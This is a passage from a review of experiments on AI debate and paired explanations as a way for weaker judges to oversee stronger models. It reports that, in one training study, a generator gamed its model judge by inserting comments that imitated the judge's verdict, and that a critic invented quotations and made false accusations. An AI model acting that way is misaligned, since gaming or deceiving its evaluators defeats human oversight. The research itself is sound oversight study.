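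The generator could still improve under these conditions, as long as a correct solution had a somewhat better chance than an incorrect one. That might be acceptable if the aim is to train a generator and discard the criticisms. With paired explanations, however, the user is the judge, so the system fails if its explanations mislead them.

Kenton and colleagues used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model for both roles and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, whose parameters stayed fixed. By itself, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The other model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This setup imitates a future in which people, or an older model, have to supervise a system more capable than they are.

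They compared the debate with two other arrangements. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution, with no critic. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which gives an approximate upper limit on what better judging could achieve. They otherwise used the answer key only to measure the results.

To detect exploitation, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient to track how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. The coefficient is 1 if the judge is always right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is more informative than accuracy here, because a judge who accepted every solution would be 75% accurate if 75% of the solutions were correct.

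In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. The generator's accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. With a critic, the reward rose less and the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

| Arrangement | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
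| Generator alone, model judge | 72.6% |
| Generator and critic, model judge | 74.7% |
| Generator alone, answer key | 77.3% |

The critic added 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7, which Kenton and colleagues report as recovering 45% of the performance gap. They consider the stability more important than the higher peak. Without an answer key, nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall, so nobody knows when to stop training.

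The baseline generator used a crude trick of adding comments to its solutions that were written to look like the judge's own verdict. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

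### How far the critic's success carries over

The critic was not especially honest. It learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem. Most versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it was rewarded only for defeating the generator. If a model that writes paired explanations were rewarded only for persuasion, telling it to be fair would probably have as little effect.

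Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this but left too little room to explain a subtle error. Parrish and colleagues' limit of about 85 words falls within this range, so it may also be a useful safeguard in training.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator reply improved both the judge's performance and the generator's accuracy, though it had not helped with the normal judge. A reader who can't check much may therefore benefit most from seeing a reply. Quotation checks like those Khan and colleagues used would also have caught the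 invented quotations.

In another test, the judge chose between two solutions that the generator had written independently. The generator learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This counts against the hope that tricks will cancel out when both sides use them. The comparison with paired explanations is imperfect, since both solutions could have the same answer and neither had to defend an assigned one. Still, the critic seems to have helped by responding to the generator's text, which an independently written argument cannot do.

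The numerical results should also be read with caution. Kenton and colleagues ran the baseline three times, the debate four times with different settings, and the answer-key version once. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower learning could explain part of the delay in exploitation, but would not obviously explain the higher peak.

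Mathematics is also a favourable subject, since a judge can check a calculation but may have nothing comparable to check in a dispute about a story's mood. Even so, when Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, the critic improved only slowly. It could learn to recognise correct solutions when they rewarded it for that alone, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge, whose votes may have been too inconsistent or too hard to change.

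Finally, the critic writes refutations and does not defend a rival option. If the generator said "four hours", the critic could win by pointing to the heading "Units delivered upright" without mentioning page 41. The technician would learn not to trust the answer, but not how long to wait. However, a critic can concede that a solution is correct if its reward allows for that, while an advocate for a false option cannot concede anything.

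## Testing readers who can search the source text

Researchers can test whether paired explanations help by giving people the same questions with and without the explanations and comparing how often they choose the correct answer. Parrish and colleagues did this in two experiments in 2022, using the freelancers' arguments. In both, the judges could open and search the story, so to help, the explanations had to improve on what the judges could find themselves.

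### The single-turn experiment

Parrish and colleagues recruited 194 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, all of whom had passed a short reading test. The judges worked in three conditions:

- **Passage:** the story alone.
- **Snippets:** the story and the quotations that the writers had chosen for each option.
- **Arguments:** the story, the snippets and both written arguments.

The snippet condition is needed to tell whether a gain in the argument condition came from the quotations or from the writing around them.

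Judges first read the question and its two options for as long as they liked. They then pressed a button that revealed the rest of the material and started a 90-second timer. When the time ran out, everything disappeared and they had 30 more seconds to submit an answer. Submitting nothing counted as a wrong answer. Judges learned immediately whether they had been right.

Three judges answered each question, and no judge saw the same question in more than one condition. The judges alternated between conditions over three rounds, in a random, balanced order, so that practice would not favour any condition.

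Judges earned a base payment of $0.15 per question and a bonus of $0.40 for a correct answer. The low base and larger bonus were meant to discourage guessing, but the payments alone gave little protection against it. A judge who took 90 seconds per question and got 65% right would earn $16.40 an hour, while one who guessed after 20 seconds would average $0.35 per question, or $63 an hour.

Parrish and colleagues also made about 10% of the tasks catch trials, easy questions that any attentive judge should get right. In the passage condition, a quick search would find the answer. In the other two conditions, the wrong option came with snippets or an argument from a different question. Judges who scored below 60% on at least five catch trials in one condition could not continue, which excluded 6.2% of judges.

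That low figure is only partly reassuring, because if the judges had shared the released questions equally, each would have answered about 23 per condition and seen only two or three catch trials, too few for the rule to apply. Among judges who completed at least five catch trials, however, the median score was 88.9%. Careless guessing would pull accuracy toward 50% in every condition, so it would be more likely to hide a difference between conditions than to create one.

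### Accuracy with snippets and with arguments

Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for each way in which earlier readers' votes had selected the distractor:

| Readers who had picked the distractor | Passage | Snippets | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed and untimed | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| All questions (estimate) | 67.2% | 73.2% | 70.6% |

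About half of the questions belong to the first group, and the estimate in the last row assumes that the rest divide evenly between the other two. By this estimate, the snippets raised accuracy by 6 points and adding the arguments lowered it by 2.6. If the rest divided differently, the loss from adding the arguments would be between 2.2 and 3.1 points.

Judges who had both the snippets and the arguments still did about 3 points better than judges who had only the story. The arguments failed in the sense that judges did better with the snippets alone.

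In the table, judges in the passage condition did best on the questions where only timed readers had picked the distractor. This puzzled Parrish and colleagues, who had expected judges to struggle most with distractors that had fooled timed readers, since both groups were searching in a hurry. Perhaps those distractors were tempting only at first glance. The judges had twice as long to search as the earlier readers, and people who knew the whole story had not found these options especially tempting.

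The judges' preference for longer arguments and more snippets was large compared with these differences. Two extra snippets made them about 8 points more likely to choose an option, and 50 extra words made them about 6 points more likely. These are averages from a simple linear model, but they suggest that judges often responded to the amount of support rather than its quality.

### The survey on distrust

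Parrish and colleagues invited the 102 judges who had completed at least ten tasks in every condition to take a paid survey, and 91 responded. Of these, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 (23%) said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them partway through because they found them too misleading. The researchers could not classify the answers of the other 19.

Judges who said they read the arguments were neither more nor less accurate in the argument condition than judges who said they did not. But judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate in both conditions that included snippets. The comparison for arguments could have missed a modest effect. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing 51 judges with 21 would give a margin of error of about 5 points.

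Distrust could also have made a real benefit look smaller. If 23% of all judges ignored the arguments, a 5-point gain among the others would be slightly less than 4 points overall. But this effect cannot turn a gain into a loss, so it does not explain why accuracy fell when judges saw the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues consider general distrust a logical and perhaps desirable response, since half the arguments supported false answers. But they had not intended judges to stop reading the arguments altogether. In a deployed system, a user who has been misled a few times may ignore good arguments along with bad ones.

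### How small an effect the experiment could detect

Whether a null result (a finding of no clear effect) is informative depends on how large an effect the experiment could have missed. The released data contain 1,472 questions. With three judgements each, that gives 4,416 judgements per condition. For two conditions with accuracy near *p* = 0.7 and *n* judgements each, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

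1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.42/4,416) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points.

Parrish and colleagues do not state how many questions they used in each condition, and did not release all their data. With 14 writers, at most 26 passages per writer and two writers per passage, there could have been up to 182 passages and about 2,400 questions. That would reduce the margin to 1.5 points.

Both figures wrongly assume that the judgements are independent. Three judges who read the same misleading argument will tend to make the same mistake, and each judge's skill affects all their answers. If judges' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 7 points, that variation alone would widen the margin from 1.9 to about 2.3 points. Some of the dependence cancels out in the comparison, because a hard question is hard in every condition. A margin of 3 points is a cautious allowance for the rest.

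With that margin, the effect of adding arguments lies between a loss of 5.6 points and a gain of 0.4. This is fairly strong evidence against a useful benefit from these arguments in this setting, but it does not firmly establish that they do harm. The snippets clearly help, by between 3 and 9 points.

### The two-turn experiment

Parrish and colleagues then tested whether counter-arguments would help. They also changed how they chose judges, how much time the judges had and how the judges could answer.

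The researchers hired judges through Upwork this time, asking applicants to write two short pieces, including a persuasive story about their favourite fruit. From 144 applications, they chose 32 people for a pilot, giving preference to teachers, writers and lawyers. The 16 who did best continued to the main experiment. The reported F(1,12) statistic suggests that the analysis covered only 13 judges, since a comparison within the same group of people normally has one fewer degree of freedom than there are people.

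In the pilot, judges read the explanations with no time limit before they could open the story. The best 16 spent a median of 73 seconds on the first set of explanations, 56 seconds on the second, and 117 seconds once they had the story. In the main experiment, Parrish and colleagues gave judges five minutes for each judgement and access to the story throughout.

Judges answered each question twice. In one condition, they saw the original snippets before their first answer and the snippets from the counter-arguments before their second. In the other, they also saw the arguments the first time and the counter-arguments the second time. There was no passage-only condition because the single-turn experiment had already shown that snippets helped.

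Judges answered with a seven-point slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and positions further from it meant more confidence. The bonus depended on the position:

| Answer | Simple scheme | Stricter scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, fully confident | +$0.60 | +$0.45 |
| Correct, moderately confident | +$0.45 | +$0.40 |
| Correct, slightly confident | +$0.30 | +$0.35 |
| Abstained | +$0.15 | +$0.20 |
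| Wrong, slightly confident | −$0.05 | −$0.17 |
| Wrong, moderately confident | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Wrong, fully confident | −$0.60 | −$0.55 |

Suppose a judge has probability *p* of being right. Under the simple scheme, a slightly confident answer earns more on average than abstaining if

0.30p − 0.05(1 − p) > 0.15,

which requires *p* to be above 57%. The stricter scheme raises this threshold to 71%. Parrish and colleagues give the thresholds as 60% and 75%, because they calculated the expected payments in steps of five points.

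The researchers introduced the stricter scheme after judges showed more confidence than expected. In a survey, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they did not want to look indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick a side. The researchers then assured judges that they would not lose the job for abstaining often. Because the stricter scheme came second, practice and this reassurance may explain some of the difference in results between the schemes.

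### Results with counter-arguments

| Scheme | Material | Judgement | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Snippets | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Simple | Snippets | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Simple | Snippets and arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Simple | Snippets and arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
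| Stricter | Snippets | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Stricter | Snippets | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Stricter | Snippets and arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Stricter | Snippets and arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Under the simple scheme, judges who saw the arguments answered wrongly about 3 percentage points more often. They were also confidently wrong more often and confidently right less often. Under the stricter scheme, the rate of wrong answers was almost the same with and without arguments, but judges who saw the arguments abstained slightly more. None of these differences was statistically significant.

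The counter-arguments added very little. Under the simple scheme, accuracy hardly changed between the first and second judgements. Under the stricter scheme, correct answers rose by 4.1 points after judges saw the counter-arguments, but also by 3.4 points when judges saw only the extra quoted snippets, so most of the gain must have come from the snippets or the additional time with the story.

Judges answered less often under the stricter scheme. Averaged over the other conditions, wrong answers fell from 18.9% to 13.5% and correct answers from 73.7% to 63.8%. If nothing else had changed, judges would have been right on about 65% of the extra questions they abstained from. This is below the 71% threshold, so abstaining was the better choice on average.

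Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may be more harmful when little is at stake. The pattern in the table fits this, but they found no significant interaction between the arguments and the payment scheme.

With only 13 judges, the margin of error is much wider than in the single-turn experiment. Parrish and colleagues do not report the number of questions, but suppose that each judge answered 50 with arguments and 50 without. At 80% accuracy, chance alone would give the individual differences a standard deviation of about 8 points. The 95% margin for the average difference would then be

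2.18 × 8/√13 ≈ 4.8 points.

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference when that difference is about 1.4 times its margin of error. That is roughly 4 points for the single-turn experiment and 7 for the two-turn one. The null result for counter-arguments is therefore much weaker evidence, and a benefit of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Possible reasons the arguments did not help

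The 90-second limit is probably not the main reason the arguments didn't help. The median judge finished in 57 seconds in the argument condition, and judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. While the freelancers were still writing, Parrish and colleagues also tested limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with a separate group of judges. They report slightly lower accuracy at 120 seconds than at 90 in the main text, but small gains from longer limits, mainly in the passage condition, in an appendix. Either way, extra time did not make the arguments noticeably more useful. Five minutes did not produce a clear benefit in the two-turn experiment either.

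A different kind of time pressure may have affected judges in the single-turn experiment. Two maximum-length arguments contain about 170 words and take roughly 40 seconds to read. The median time was only 3 seconds longer with arguments than with snippets alone, so many judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the snippets and the story. The payments encouraged this. At $16.40 an hour, 40 seconds of a judge's time is worth about $0.18, so reading the arguments would have had to raise accuracy by 46 percentage points for the judge to break even. Even arguments with useful points could lower accuracy if they distract judges from better evidence.

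Carelessness among the crowdworkers does not explain the result well. The catch trials showed that most of the judges tested were paying attention, and the more carefully selected judges in the two-turn experiment did no better with arguments. However, Parrish and colleagues chose those judges by how accurately they answered after seeing the story, which may have favoured people who were good at checking a text over those good at weighing arguments.

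The two-turn experiment is also weak evidence against the idea that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently. Most counter-arguments responded to the opposing argument but still brought no clear gain. However, the experiment was small and allowed only one reply, so the last writer on each side never had to defend a claim. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters have a stronger reason not to lie when they may always face another reply. Their experiment also let judges ask questions, unlike either of the 2022 experiments.

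Later experiments with language models as judges have had mixed results. Elasky and Nakasako found that showing a judge only the debaters' answers worked at least as well as including the debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports gains from debate in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and links the gains to judges that used criticism as a reason to verify an answer.

The data better fit the view that the snippets already contained most of the useful information. Snippets raised accuracy, and the judges who reported reading them did better. Several judges in the two-turn experiment also said they relied on snippets, mainly to rule out an option. In the freezer example, the quotations from pages 7 and 41 would lead the technician to both rules. She could then see the heading "Units delivered upright" herself, so an argument about draining oil would add little.

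The snippet condition was already a form of paired explanation, since the quotations supported opposite answers. It is unclear whether this opposition mattered, because snippets may help simply by pointing readers to relevant parts of a long text. Quotations selected by a neutral reader would be a useful control. The experiment also lacked a condition with the story and arguments but no snippets, which would test whether the arguments help without the quotations.

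Searching also works fairly well on these questions. In the timed test that Pang and colleagues used to build the dataset, readers with 45 seconds and four options answered 48.2% correctly. Their average rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search. Suppose that a reader either finds the answer, on a share *k* of the questions, or guesses among *m* options. Accuracy is then

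k + (1 − k)/m.

By this formula, Pang and colleagues' readers found the answer to 31% of their questions, and the judges in the passage condition found the answer to 34% of theirs. The two sets of questions differ, so the similarity may be partly luck. The share rises to 46% with snippets and falls to 41% with both snippets and arguments.

Searching alone therefore left about two-thirds of the questions unresolved, so the arguments could have helped with many of them. But judges may have preferred to search the story, where they could check what they found, rather than read arguments they knew might be misleading. Michael and colleagues suspect that this is one reason the 2022 experiments found no benefit. Later experiments hid the story from judges. The pilot for the two-turn experiment had also hidden it briefly, since judges gave two answers before they could open it. Parrish and colleagues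 report how long those answers took but not how accurate they were.

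## Testing judges who lack the source text or the expertise

In 2023, Michael and colleagues used the QuALITY stories again, this time with judges who did not have access to them. A debate between two opposing advocates helped these judges more than a single adviser did. Later researchers replaced the stories with disputed factual claims, programming problems and puzzles, where the judge can read the whole question but may not know enough to answer it. Their results are less consistent and depend a good deal on what debate is compared with.

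### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues used hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. The questions also had to need more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely settle the answer. For the wrong option, they used the one that untimed readers had most often named the best distractor.

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The judge began each debate by stating a probability for each option. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then everyone took turns until the judge chose to stop. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as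 genuine. In consultancy, the adviser had twice as much space per turn.

Judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average score, which was

S = log₂ p − 0.05t,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave the correct option and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who put 90% on the correct option after two extra rounds scored −0.25. One who said 50% and stopped at once scored −1.

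| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human advocates, debate had a 10-point advantage over consultancy (p = 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 21 points. That calculation treats the sessions as independent, although some shared a story or even a question. The sessions also were not randomly assigned to debate or consultancy. Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February and developed the consultancy condition only in June, after the group of participants had changed. They ran partial checks for these problems.

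The average consultancy score is below −1, so judges would have scored better by answering 50% and ending the session. This is possible at 74% accuracy because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who ends with 10% on the correct option loses 3.3 points.

Human consultants who defended a wrong option fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges' mistakes had different causes in consultancy and debate. In 13 of the 25 consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 11 of the 24 debate mistakes, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in six the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim.

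With GPT-4 as the advocate, debate had no advantage over a single consultant. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters and often repeated passages it had already quoted. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong option, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. A consultant that lies badly misleads judges less, so an opponent has less to correct.

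### How much the hidden text explains

The judges' ability to search the story may not be why the 2022 experiments found no benefit, because Michael and colleagues also made other changes. They used experienced debaters, allowed repeated replies, let judges ask questions and chose harder questions.

A rough calculation suggests that the hidden text is not the whole explanation. As in the earlier estimate for the 2022 judges, let *k* be the share of questions on which a judge can find the answer alone, with guesses on the rest. If debate settles a share *e* of the questions that the judge could not, it adds

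e(1 − k)/2

to the judge's accuracy. In 91% of debates, the judges' opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so *k* was close to 0, and reaching 84% takes an *e* of 0.68. For the 2022 judges, *k* was about 0.34, so an equally useful debate would have raised their accuracy by 22 points. Even if debate could settle every question that a search would also settle, so that the two overlapped as much as possible, the gain would have been 17 points. The snippets and arguments together added about 3.

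The 2022 arguments were therefore probably less useful in themselves, or judges paid less attention to them because they had the story. An experiment that showed all judges the same debates but gave only some judges the story would separate these explanations.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, varied what the judge lacked. They had weaker language models judge stronger ones on questions about a text and on mathematics, programming, logic and problems that included images. They compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side.

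When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate still outperformed consultancy. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the comparison with no help as showing little benefit from debate in those tasks. Debate could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model.

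### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In the story experiments, judges had no reason to favour either answer beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied a subject on which people already had strong views. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They decided whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles.

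In debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds, and the judge could question either. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a verdict that was right about half the time. The researchers gave the models reference sources to cite. Judges recorded a verdict before and after each session, and each condition had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
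|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise a 15.2-point improvement for judges who accepted the consensus, which is the gap between their final accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). Debate raised these judges' accuracy by 6.9 points and the sceptics' by 7.0. Consultancy lowered accuracy for judges who accepted the consensus but raised it for sceptics. This difference between the groups is uncertain, since the test of whether the effect of debate depended on prior belief gave p = 0.13.

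No group judged a claim twice without help, so some of the 7 points might come from judges spending longer on the claim. A session took about 11 minutes. Consultancy judges also had time to reconsider and did not improve, but half of them were listening to someone argue for the wrong verdict.

### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have weak opinions, such as nuclear fusion, mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it supported research into them but gave up because they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges were not supposed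 to look anything up.

Carro and colleagues report 507 participants across five experiments, but the main result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 judges. Two other groups followed the same steps before discussing the question with other people or with language models, so their answers before the discussion test the same thing.

| Group | Judges | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Corrected p |
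|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 0.028 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 | 1.0 |

The last column uses the Holm method, which raises p-values to allow for the number of tests. Without this correction, the p-value for the 92 judges would be about 0.003, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. These judges gave up 35% of their wrong answers but only 11% of their right ones. But their initial accuracy was unusually low, and their final accuracy has a margin of error of 10 points, a range that includes the 50% they would get by guessing.

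Pooling the three debate groups gives a steadier estimate. The 324 judges' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% after they read the debates, a gain of about 10 points with a margin of error of 5. This is good evidence of an improvement, though a smaller one than the 16 points in the main result.

The evidence that debate did better than consultancy is weaker. A significant gain in one group and no significant gain in another does not establish a difference between them. Accuracy rose 16.3 points with debate and fell 2.5 points with consultancy, a difference of 18.8 points with a margin of error of about 17. With all three debate groups included, the difference falls to 12.7 points, which is smaller than its margin of error of about 15. The consultancy group was small and had a different mix of people, with 48 who held the correct general belief about their topic and 32 who did not.

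A fifth group of 89 read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. This result only weakly supports the researchers' suggestion that the benefit carries over to related questions.

The materials also have faults. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts verified them. They also required each debater to stay consistent with a broad position on the topic. The advocate for the false statement about aviation policy therefore had to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while the opponent could cite Concorde. This should make the false side easier to detect, yet four in ten judges ended with the wrong answer.

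### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. Without instructions about what to believe, the larger models were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything, presumably because the facts were in their training data. With the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant, and it fell about as much with consultancy. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% with the debates.

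The researchers also told some judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic, so that about half would start out wrong, as people did. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points for GPT-4o and by 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made little difference for three other models. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward whichever belief it had been told to hold. These instructions may imitate human opinions poorly, because they told the model both to keep its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

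In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest why results with model judges vary so much. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which ask for a grid that follows the pattern in a few examples. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge, which could see the full problem, decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

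The judge's score was macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect ones. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of 44%, because its F1 for incorrect solutions is zero.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the solution: consultancy | Judge checked the solution: debate |
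|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are significant and the last two differences are not. For the first pairing, simpler instructions helped the judge do better without a critic, which halved the gain to 7.3 points. The reported range of 7 to 16 points comes from the two sets of instructions.

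Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present. These judges tended to summarise the disagreement instead of working through the solution, as the last two columns show for verdicts that turned out correct.

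A further test supports the point about the critic's ability. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as large as the debater, the gain fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because a judge that can find the errors itself has less need of a critic. The judge's score rose from 69.2% to 80.5% in consultancy, but only from 83.3% to 83.7% in debate.

It is less clear whether the judge's checking matters separately. There were only five pairings, and the same two failed both conditions, so the data cannot show what would happen if a good critic faced a judge that did not check. Elasky and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. Before relying on debate, a developer could still test for both conditions by measuring how well the critic and the judge each classify solutions and then reading a sample of the judge's reasoning.

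Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the pairings where debate helped, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. This is encouraging for single-turn explanations, but the critic wrote that statement after reading the solution and was free to agree with it. Its choice to agree or disagree was therefore evidence, and a judge that copied it would have scored as well as the critic. The judges who benefited did score within 3 points of their critics. Paired explanations don't provide this evidence, so the reader has to decide from the reasons alone.

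### Gains over an adviser and gains over no help

The table below sets these experiments beside the earlier ones with human judges. "Alone" means the judge's accuracy without explanations, or before reading them.

| Study | Hidden from the judge | Turns per side | Judge | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Nothing | 1 | People | Story alone, snippets | Alone 67.2%, snippets 73.2%, snippets and arguments 70.6% |
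| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Nothing | 2 | People | Snippets | No significant difference |
| Michael and colleagues | Story | 2.7 on average | People | Consultancy | Alone about 50%, consultancy 74%, debate 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Story | 3 | People | Question alone, consultancy | Alone 60%, consultancy 78%, debate 88% |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | A text in some tasks, nothing in others | Several | Models | Answering alone, consultancy | Better than consultancy; little benefit over answering alone when nothing was hidden |
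| Rahman and colleagues | No story; debaters received sources | 3 | People | Earlier verdict, consultancy | Debate 63.2% to 70.1%, consultancy 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | No text, but judges lacked expertise | 3 | People | Earlier answer, consultancy | Debate 41.3% to 57.6%, consultancy 51.3% to 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | No text | 3 | Models | Earlier answer, consultancy | Mixed, from clear gains to large losses |
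| Elasky and colleagues | Nothing | Critic's first statement, then 2 | Models | Solution alone, consultancy | Gain over consultancy of 7 to 16 points on three pairings, none on two |

The 50% figure for Michael and colleagues is the judges' own estimate of their chances of answering correctly. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the questions and answer options got 60% right on similar questions, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

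When the story was hidden, even an adviser who was wrong half the time raised accuracy by at least 14 points. Most of the improvement over judging without help in those experiments therefore came from access to someone who had read the story and could quote it, and adding an opponent raised accuracy by about 10 points more. In the two experiments on factual claims, the single adviser did not help people. The adviser may have helped only when the story was hidden because those judges knew every marked quotation was genuine, so even a dishonest adviser had to give them some true evidence.

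An obvious objection is that consultancy is too easy to beat. Developers do not normally ask a question-answering system to defend a false answer half the time. The detailed results from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters:

| What the single adviser argued for | Sessions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct verdict | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| The wrong verdict | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

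Judges did better with a truthful adviser than with a debate, which left them at 70.1%. If an adviser is right on a share *r* of the claims, and judges respond to it as they did here, their expected accuracy is

0.839r + 0.374(1 − r).

This reaches 70.1% when *r* is about 0.70. An adviser that was right more often than that would have helped these judges more than debate did. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 86% for Michael and colleagues' experiment, if honest and dishonest consultants were equally common. These thresholds are approximate because judges who knew that an adviser was usually right would trust it more, and an honest mistake may be easier or harder to notice than a deliberate case for a false answer.

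Michael and colleagues chose this harsh comparison to imitate the worst outcome of training on human approval. Because the adviser's reliability is fixed at 50%, the judge also learns nothing from which side the adviser takes, just as in debate. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether an opponent helps a judge assess evidence, but it does not show that a user would be better off with two arguments than with an ordinary assistant's best answer.

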